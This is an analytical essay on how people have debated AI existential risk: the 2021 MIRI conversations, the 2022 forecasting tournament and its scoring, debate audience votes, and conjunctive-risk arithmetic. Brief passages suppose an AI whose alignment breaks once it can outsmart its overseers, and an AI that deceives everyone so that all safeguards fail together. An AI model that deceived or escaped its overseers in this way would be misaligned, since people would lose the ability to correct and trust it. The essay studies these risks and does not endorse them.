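The second reason raises the question of why alignment might generalize less well than capability, which MIRI gives as the conversation's subject. The worry is that when an AI meets situations unlike its training, it will still be skilled but will no longer behave well. Yudkowsky later used himself as an example. Evolution selected his ancestors for spreading their genes, but he doesn't care at all about spreading his. Shah thought there was a real chance that an AI's plans would serve an acceptable goal anyway. Christiano shared part of the worry. He expected that when an alignment method failed, it would work until the AI could outsmart its overseers and then break down, with results that had little to do with what they wanted.

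Yudkowsky also had a theory about why other people were more hopeful. He thought they described their plans so abstractly that the details could change from one question to the next. When asked how powerful an AI that "just helps humans" would be, they would picture it handing over recipes for molecular machines, but when asked how safe it would be, they would picture it giving a mathematician a hint. He claimed that any consistent story about the underlying mechanisms would be less hopeful than such a mixture, and worried that people might learn this only through a rare kind of experience. Shah replied, "I do not in fact understand why that is true". The criticism may be fair to many plans, but to test it on Shah's, Yudkowsky would have needed to show which of its details conflicted.

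### The open discussion

The series ended with an open discussion on the forum LessWrong, where the main participants were most likely to answer questions on March 2, 2022. By then the logs ran to almost 200,000 words. When a reader asked what the goal had been, Shah said he hadn't been trying to change anyone's probability of doom. He wanted to learn other people's models, and said that coming to believe a new one would probably be worth more to him than the rest of a year's work. Yudkowsky's model, as Shah understood it, implied that Shah's research was useless. Shah hadn't come to believe it, but he was confident he could now state Yudkowsky's position much better than before. He admitted that he was bad at noticing when he changed his mind.

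Christiano blamed the difficulty on moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky think and larger ones in how they communicate. He described his own method as something like drawing random samples of possible futures, and he distrusted neat stories that fit everything. Ngo expected further debate to run into the same differences over abstractions. He thought it would be more productive to absorb Yudkowsky's worldview thoroughly enough to rederive its conclusions and explain them in new ways.

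Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with Shah that people should compare models, and he listed important questions on which researchers still disagreed. *What is AI alignment about* (2022), a blog post by a skeptic who had dipped into the discussion, preserves the list. Its sixteen entries fall under five headings:

- **Alignment:** how hard it is, in what way it is hard, and which research might help.
- **Deployment:** what the first general AI systems should do, and whether to plan for one drastic act or a slow spread of regulations and agreements.
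- **Information:** how much secrecy researchers need for ideas that could also make AI more capable.
- **The path to general AI:** whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how far off it is, how continuous progress will be, and whether smaller disasters will give a useful warning.
- **Actors:** whether a large company, a startup, a university group or a government gets there first, and what governments should do.

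Nine of the sixteen entries concern the path to general AI. Just one of them includes the question of how continuous progress will be, which had taken up most of Christiano's time with Yudkowsky.

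## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding even one forecast on which they differed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2022, asked 169 experts and superforecasters for dozens of forecasts about disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate, and asked them to try to change each other's minds. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, had applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Karger told 80,000 Hours that they had found individual estimates, such as the table in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but no systematic survey of what many experts thought about all these risks.

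The institute's accounts of who took part differ slightly. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its overview page, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Karger recalled about 100 superforecasters and between 80 and 100 experts, but he was probably rounding. The exact split is uncertain, but the groups were close in size. Most experts specialized in one of the risks, so someone who studied nuclear weapons counted as an expert but not as an AI expert. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

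In the first stage, everyone forecast alone, which gave the organizers a record of each person's views before any arguing began. The debates of 2008 and 2021 had no such record. In the second stage, experts and superforecasters worked in separate teams and revised their forecasts after discussing them. The organizers then merged the teams so that the two groups could argue directly. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts over the four stages.

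Karger said the team had spent about six months on definitions, because people who talk about AI risk can mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of the world's population dying within five years. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

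### Paying for forecasts about 2100

A tournament normally pays the people whose forecasts turn out best. Shortly before this one began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for distant ones. Extinction adds another problem, because nobody can collect a prize after it. Suppose a sponsor promised to pay prizes in 2100 and cut each one by a fraction equal to the square of the forecaster's error, a common scoring rule. If anyone is alive to collect, extinction has not happened, so a forecast of *p* costs *p*² of the prize, and forecasters lose least by answering 0, whatever they believe. The temptation to cheat would be small, though. On a prize of $1,000, a forecast of 3% would cost 90 cents and a forecast of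 0.38% about a cent. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better, because it is only 1.03 times as likely if the risk is 0.38% as it is if the risk is 3%.

The organizers instead paid participants for accuracy on nearer events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. For long-run questions, they paid participants for predicting one another's forecasts accurately, a method called reciprocal or intersubjective scoring. An expert who thinks AI extinction is 3% likely might predict that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5%. The organizers can check this prediction as soon as the forecasts are in.

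In the simplest form of the method, two teams of good forecasters each try to predict what the other will conclude, without talking. They have little to go on except the evidence, so each team has a reason to work out the right answer. People who do well at this seem to be more accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to long-run ones. In the tournament, though, the two groups spent weeks reading each other's explanations. The best way to predict the superforecasters' number was to listen to them, and a participant could predict it perfectly while thinking it was badly wrong.

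The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts well. On the questions about 2100, these bonuses rewarded participants for trying to persuade others but gave them no reason to change their own minds. A superforecaster who found a good argument in an expert's notes could use it to predict the experts' forecasts, and earn more, without changing her own estimate. The organizers' overview page describes the aim as explanations that "boosted the predictive accuracy of others' forecasts", but nobody can observe accuracy about 2100 yet, and a persuasive explanation can also lead readers further from the truth. Paying people to converge would have been worse, since they could have collected the money by changing their stated forecasts without changing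 their beliefs.

### What the two groups forecast

These are the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. For a single risk such as AI, "experts" means specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other natural causes | 0.004% | Virtually the same |
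| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The experts' odds of human extinction from AI were about eight times the superforecasters', and their odds of an AI catastrophe were about seven times as high. Karger drew attention to the row on natural causes. The groups agreed about asteroids, where millions of years of data provide a base rate, so the gap on AI can't be explained by a general habit of overestimating small probabilities, which he had thought the experts might have.

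The experts and superforecasters were closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. They disagreed more about how such abilities would change the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thought this helped explain the dispute about risk, since the superforecasters expected society to adopt AI gradually and under regulation. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement was probably not specific to AI.

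The format of the questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In reply to a comment, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but expected it to be weaker in the tournament because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could change the medians a great deal, but it could create the gap between the groups only if it affected one group more than the other.

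### How little they moved

The organizers had expected argument to bring the forecasts together. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that on the questions where people had disagreed most, such as whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The institute also found that few of the most active participants had changed their minds, which makes it harder to attribute the continued disagreement to people who barely took part.

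Nobody can tell whether the groups converged on the 45 short-run questions, because too few people forecast them both early and late. Karger called this a flaw of the project. The participants may have learned from one another about benchmark scores or spending on AI without changing their forecasts of extinction.

Group medians can also mislead when people leave. According to a commenter's count from the institute's report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts start at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10% and the two lowest drop out, the median doubles from 3% to 6% even though nobody has changed their mind. Dropouts could also hide real changes of mind. The finding about the most active participants is better evidence than the medians, because those people presumably stayed.

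Karger and colleagues thought that people looked for confirmation of their beliefs when feedback was too far off to embarrass them. As evidence, they pointed to the participants most worried about AI, who made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run and overestimated how worried other people were. Yudkowsky expected nearly all the years before a catastrophe to look ordinary, so someone who agreed with him would make extreme forecasts for 2100 but not for 2024, whether or not they feared embarrassment. That could explain the first finding. The second is harder to explain without such a bias, since the participants could read what other people thought.

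Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster from every source. They may not have understood others better, because people with low forecasts could score well just by assuming that everyone agreed with them. Suppose everyone makes that assumption and the median forecast is 1%. Someone whose own forecast is 0.4% misses the median by 0.6 percentage points, while someone at 10% misses it by 9.

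### Complaints from participants and readers

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

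McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work on causality, the man began to imagine that the problem might be solvable. This is a rare recorded case in the tournament of one person successfully sharing a reason with another. It worked because the doubt was specific and the doubter could read the answer for himself, although McCluskey suspected that he had other doubts they never discussed. McCluskey's broader reason for concern was harder to share. He had the impression that general-purpose AI had gone from replacing under 1% of human thinking to about 10% within a decade, but he could not turn this into solid evidence.

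A participant who doubted the risk made nearly the same complaint about the other side, saying that most of the worried participants had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious criticism of their position. If he and McCluskey were both right, the tournament mainly showed how well non-specialists persuade one another about machine learning.

One biology expert believed that synthetic biology had created new ways to kill large numbers of people, but couldn't convince the superforecasters, partly because a policy against sharing dangerous information kept some of the arguments out of the discussion. On AI, the expert had little to contribute and went along with everyone else's predictions. Copying forecasts in this way makes two groups appear closer in their views even though they haven't exchanged reasons.

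Several participants described losing interest. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and the participant thought three to five people would have been more engaging. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. A member of one team estimated that only about a third of the team had joined the discussion.

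McCluskey also thought 59 questions were far too many. The organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

The blogger Scott Alexander made the broadest version of this objection. He thought many participants had not met the arguments that AI could cause extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with dozens of other questions, was not enough for even a smart person to absorb them. One of his readers replied that the arguments are not especially hard to understand, and that the participants had probably understood them and found them implausible. The tournament's results don't show who was right, because they include what participants predicted and wrote but no test of whether they could restate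 the other side's case.

Alexander's reaction shows that someone can be persuaded by a forecast without being persuaded by the reasons for it. After thinking about the tournament, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, because of who the forecasters were and how carefully the organizers had set up the exercise. But when he read McCluskey's account of what the superforecasters had said about AI, he found their arguments familiar and weak, which made him less inclined to defer to the forecasters.

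The institute responded to these complaints mostly by planning better debates. Morris wrote that it was developing adversarial collaborations to rule out the possibility that a quirk of the tournament's method had prevented agreement. The 2023 collaboration gave participants far more time on AI alone. They hardly converged either, so a lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason the 2022 participants failed to agree.

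Other criticism was statistical. The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the tournament report in the summer of 2024, starting with *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). In a later comment on the institute's announcement, it said that the journal version of the paper seemed to have left out several of the evaluators' larger suggestions, including more statistical inference. The comparison came from a language model, and the Unjournal invited the researchers to respond. The intervals that the institute did report are also easy to misunderstand. For total extinction risk, the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the bottom, but the interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was.

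### The questions that have resolved

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few of them whether they wanted to change their estimates, and most did not. On Metaculus, whose forecasters were already more worried, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in about a year.

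The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute put the gap between the most and least accurate groups at 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

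Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given a 21.4% chance to the score that AI systems reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the superforecasters 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Across these three results and the Olympiad gold medal, the experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

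The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups tied overall, with the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on some other technologies.

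Each of the four AI results favors the experts' forecasts by a Bayes factor of between 2 and 4. Multiplying these factors, which gives about 65, would badly overstate the evidence because the results share a cause. AI improved faster than most people had expected, and someone who underestimated its progress on one question was likely to do so on all four.

The AI experts probably had the better picture of near-term AI progress, but how much that should change anyone's estimate for 2100 depends on how much of the dispute was about progress. After the tournament, the organizers asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the AI experts' figure. Most of them evidently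 doubted that even very capable AI would kill everyone, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about whether it would.

The short-run questions were also poor at separating worried participants from unworried ones. Morris noted that the two groups agreed on many of them but disagreed strongly about the risks the questions were supposed to help predict. If both groups expect the same result by a certain date, the outcome can't show which is right about 2100. This fits the lack of correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

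The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%, so a yes would favor the experts' forecast by a factor of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1. But judging by their answer about 2070, even a yes might leave the superforecasters' estimate of AI extinction at around 1%, or somewhat higher because AGI would have arrived so early.

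## Later exchanges that moved listeners or found common ground

Four months of paid argument barely shifted the forecasters of 2022, but 35 of 89 people changed their answers after an hour-long public lecture at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what the audience thought before and after the lecture, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13.

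### An hour at Harvard

Attendees answered anonymously online, choosing from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the first and second answers of 89. The average estimate, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

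The less people had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

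One more person had heard nothing at all. The result in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine of these people changed their answers, and all nine went up. If up and down were equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. The last row is much weaker evidence, because only two of the self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gotten more out of the objections Kestin raised, such as whether language models could be easier to align because they learn from human data. That may be so, but two people could have changed their answers for almost any reason.

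This audience was already worried. AI specialists who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5%. How big a change looks depends on the starting point. Going from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The same factor would take the median skeptic of 2023 from 0.1% to 0.23%, and the Harvard survey would not have recorded that change because its lowest range covered everything under 5%.

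Starting points don't explain the differences within the hall, though, because familiarity had no significant correlation with people's first estimates. One possible explanation is ignorance in Lohn's sense, since newcomers who said 50% probably had less evidence for that estimate. Another is that the familiar attendees had already taken Soares's arguments into account.

The survey can't show whether the shifts lasted, because nobody asked the attendees again later. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People who have just listened to a case for danger may feel some pressure to report more worry, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when someone impressed by the talk might decide they had known very little before it. Soares also had no opponent, because Kestin, who had collected counterarguments from colleagues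 and people in AI safety, was there as a moderator. Soares answered those counterarguments and also co-wrote the study.

### Audience votes

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion at the start, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3% swing to the opposing side, which won. Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the swing at 4%.

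A swing this small is hard to interpret. The voting system apparently failed at the end, and the organizers collected the second vote by email, so the second group of voters may have differed from the first. Even with two random samples of 1,000 people from the same hall, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about two points.

In a news item a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the 3-point swing is a net figure and doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 20% of the audience had moved to the skeptics' side and 17% had moved the other way, the swing would have been the same. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares could count the people who moved in each direction because they had matched the answers.

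The motion also didn't specify a probability, which is what the two camps disagree about. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both vote yes, so the vote can't show whether listeners changed their estimates. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a response from the concerned side, lists several ways in which the speakers talked past each other. In a comment, its author imagines accusing an opponent of ignoring how bad eight billion deaths would be. The imagined opponent replies that the chance of such an accident is vanishingly small, nowhere near 10%, and the author welcomes this as the real crux.

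It also can't show which reason moved them. LeCun expected AI to surpass people eventually but thought we would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it would stay below human ability for a long time. A listener could have joined the skeptics because of either argument, or because two well-known scientists seemed relaxed. Jonah Wilberg, a commenter on an online forum, suggested that novelty had favored the skeptics. The mainstream articles he had seen often dismissed existential risk just as a distraction from nearer problems, so detailed skeptical arguments might have been new to this audience. If he is right, the Munk and Harvard audiences could both have moved toward the arguments they had heard less often before, though in opposite directions.

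The audience also voted when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street in 2011. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterward, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, in what the moderator called a "highly unscientific tally". If both sides had lost the same proportion of their supporters, the count would have been about 34 to 31, so Hanson owed his win to two or three people. He played down the result, remarking that contrarians usually "win" such events. He had also gained votes in an earlier debate with the economist Bryan Caplan.

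The bigger change at Jane Street was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson approved, telling them, "You should be undecided." At Harvard, average confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people with only a little familiarity. The measures differ, and some people at Jane Street may not have voted a second time. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if listeners become less sure after hearing a capable opponent and surer after hearing a single advocate. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people really had updated their beliefs. It may be, but people who had simply decided to trust the speaker would probably feel more confident too.

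Debates on other questions about AI can change many listeners' minds. VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes a debate over whether to believe in AI's promises, with no particular focus on catastrophe. The reporter arrived on AI's side but switched, as did much of the hall. In the final live vote, 59% supported the skeptical motion and 30% opposed it. Online, only 40% (57 votes) supported it. The two audiences followed the same debate and reached opposite verdicts, so a vote probably reflects the audience at least as much as the arguments.

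### Looking for agreement instead of converts

Some later exchanges tried to identify disagreements rather than convert anyone. In April 2025, two groups published widely read and very different accounts of the future. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves very rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, people from both groups spent two days at a workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who attended, then drafted a joint statement, which both sides rewrote until they were satisfied. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in the magazine Asterisk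 that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The two groups agreed on eleven points. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until it arrives, they expected AI to behave like a normal technology, because each automated task would leave a bottleneck somewhere else. If it arrived within a decade, they thought the results would not be normal at all. Neither group expected it before 2029. They thought AI might soon outscore experts on most existing tests and still be unable, at the end of 2029, to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.

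The group agreed on more about policy than one might expect, given that it included two prominent skeptics. Everyone accepted that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also thought that rapid improvement of AI in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it. The two sides could agree on all this despite their different forecasts, because precautions can be worth taking even if the danger is unlikely.

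Their remaining disagreement was close to the subject of the 2008 debate. Kapoor and Narayanan thought nobody would create strong AGI just by making models larger in a laboratory. It would have to learn from experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. They expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI 2027 group thought AI would more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan also put more trust in controls outside the AI, which the AI 2027 group expected to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

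Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 group did report new estimates. Between April and November, their median dates for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033, respectively. This brought them a little closer to Kapoor and Narayanan, but the three forecasters attributed the change to events since April and improvements to their own forecasting model. As with the concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023, there was no sign that the other side's reasons had narrowed the gap.

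The agreement about the next few years also makes the rest of the dispute harder to settle. A high test score in 2027 or a bungled flight booking in 2029 would surprise neither group, so its Bayes factor would be close to 1. Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into this problem when they looked for something to bet on. Kapoor and Narayanan did grant that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. A reader of the joint statement asked the other side whether AI that did 60–70% of AI research work, and left the creative part to people, would be enough to start the rapid acceleration they expected. The two groups said they were working together on measurements to tell the two futures apart early.

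People can list what they agree on without seeing the world as the other side does. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, has sections on why a "middle ground" with AI 2027 is hard to find and on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. Still, both groups approved the wording of the joint statement, which is good evidence that each could describe the other's position in terms the other accepted. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also try to turn polarized debate into concrete strategy. They propose that humanity needs ways of living with AI that leave people meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop them. People can work on both without first agreeing on how likely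 catastrophe is.

### Did the newcomers receive reasons?

The Harvard results suggest that people are easier to move when the arguments are new to them. This may partly explain why the debaters of 2008 and 2021, who knew the subject well, moved so little. If Scott Alexander was right that many participants in the 2022 tournament had not met the arguments before, the tournament doesn't fit this pattern well, because they hardly moved either. But most of the superforecasters began with very low estimates, so even a moderate change in their odds would look small. They also read the arguments in comment threads, mostly from anonymous strangers, while the Harvard audience heard them in person from an author, in a hall at a famous university.

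The larger shift among newcomers at Harvard gives little help in deciding whether reasons or trust moved listeners, because both would produce it. Newcomers hear arguments that are new to them, and they also learn that an apparently knowledgeable person is very worried. People who have followed the subject for years already know the arguments, and they know that equally knowledgeable people disagree with Soares.

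An experiment could do better by randomly assigning people to one of three talks. One group would hear Soares make his full case, a second would hear only who he is and what he concludes, and a third would hear the same arguments as the first from an unknown speaker. If the second group changed their views as much as the first, the arguments would have added little to his authority, while an equal change in the third group would mean the arguments could persuade people without it. Some months later, the researchers could test how well people understood the case by asking them to apply it to an AI system the talk didn't mention and to answer a good skeptical reply.

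## Premises the participants did not state

By the end of the 2023 study, the skeptical and concerned participants could list each other's best arguments, yet their median estimates of the risk were still 0.12% and 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues connected the disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. Most of the exchanges since 2008 have involved such assumptions about four questions: which past events are comparable to the arrival of advanced AI, how far to trust an argument of many steps that nobody has demonstrated, which side has to prove its case, and how well society responds to danger. People sometimes argued about these questions openly, but more often they took an answer for granted and reasoned from it.

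### Which past events count

The skeptics of 2023 assumed that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants reasoned from the less intelligent species that died out after humans arrived. By that comparison, humanity is in serious trouble once AI becomes much more capable than people.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that new technology takes a long time to spread. Each reason draws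 on experience with earlier technologies, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles them.

Even someone who accepts the other side's comparison to the fate of other species has to decide which species humans would resemble. Blake, a skeptic (the names are aliases), asked who in their right mind would try to wipe out every cockroach on earth. Cockroaches are still thriving, but humans did wipe out the mammoths, or at least helped to.

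Hanson and Yudkowsky also had no agreed rule in 2008 for choosing among precedents such as farming, industry and the human brain.

### Many steps or many safeguards

Gus, another skeptic, objected to risk assessments "based on thought experiments not evidence", and Blake compared the concerned group's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Stella, a concerned participant, put the objection more carefully in her summary of the skeptics' case, writing that arguments with long chains of reasoning, vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong. Ngo had raised a similar point in 2021 when he asked Yudkowsky what his theory had predicted in advance, and Hanson's demand for tested abstractions came from much the same distrust. Yudkowsky thought people had no choice but to reason from causes about something as new as self-improving AI.

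The skeptics' distrust of long arguments was closely tied to the arithmetic of conjunctive outcomes, which occur only if several things all happen. Many skeptics said that extinction would take "many steps". Yael, a concerned participant, summarized the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as an argument for concern.

Suppose disaster requires five steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of disaster is

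0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%

Now suppose a second forecaster thinks survival requires five safeguards to hold, and that each is 90% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of disaster is about 41%. This estimate is five times as high as the first forecaster's, even though the first thinks every step toward disaster is more likely than not and the second thinks every safeguard will probably work.

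The two forecasters used different numbers, but the framing has a large effect even when the numbers are the same. Suppose there are five protections, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. If they are backups, disaster requires all five to fail, and its chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If every one is essential, a single failure is enough, and the chance is 41%. The difference comes entirely from whether the protections are treated as backups or as essential, which the forecaster decided when listing them, before weighing any evidence about them.

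The assumption of independence matters too. If all five protections would fail for the same reason, perhaps because the AI has deceived everyone involved, they fail together or not at all, and the risk is 10% in either framing. So instead of exchanging lists, the two sides could ask which protections would still work if another one failed, and which failures have a common cause. Engineers routinely ask this about existing systems, but for an AI that nobody has built, the answer would depend partly on theory.

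### Which side has to prove its case

The 2023 participants' arguments about an AI's goals also mirrored each other. Skeptics said that an AI could have a vast range of goals and that getting rid of humans would help achieve only a small portion of them. Riley, a concerned participant, called the goal of preserving human civilization and its autonomy a "very narrow and delicate target" that an AI would almost certainly miss unless someone aimed it there. Each side treated its own expectation as the default and wanted the other to explain why an AI's goals would fall within the small set.

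Both sides could be right about the proportions if few possible goals involve hatred of humans, few involve care for them, and most involve neither. The question is then what an indifferent AI would do with us. Gus imagined that it might be happy to spend all its time on pure mathematics. Xander, from the concerned group, expected it to find other uses for the atoms on the earth's surface. Neither side can win this narrower dispute by pointing out how many goals there are.

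In CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, Lohn describes a die with one visible star and three unseen sides. The example shows how the burden of proof can affect a probability estimate. Asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say 1/6, because you know of only one. Asked whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. People who think danger needs proving will tend to hear the first question, while those who think safety needs proving will tend to hear the second.

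In 2021, Christiano assumed progress would be gradual unless there were good reasons to expect a jump, while Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on anyone who had a plan for surviving.

A burden of proof makes sense in court, where someone has to decide even when the evidence is inconclusive. A forecaster who gives a probability has no default verdict, so any assumption about who bears the burden ends up in the starting estimate, where it is hard to see. Some skeptics assigned the burden differently for policy and for forecasts. One put it on the concerned side for forecasts but on AI developers for policy, saying that policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high.

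### How well society responds

James, a skeptic, thought AI experts underestimated how many guardrails society would build and how much good imperfect ones would do. Teshi, from the concerned group, thought AI companies would have to be "exceptionally careful & paranoid" and expected them not to be. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Like the skeptics, the superforecasters of 2022 had expected society to adopt AI gradually and under regulation. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky had drawn different lessons from the pandemic.

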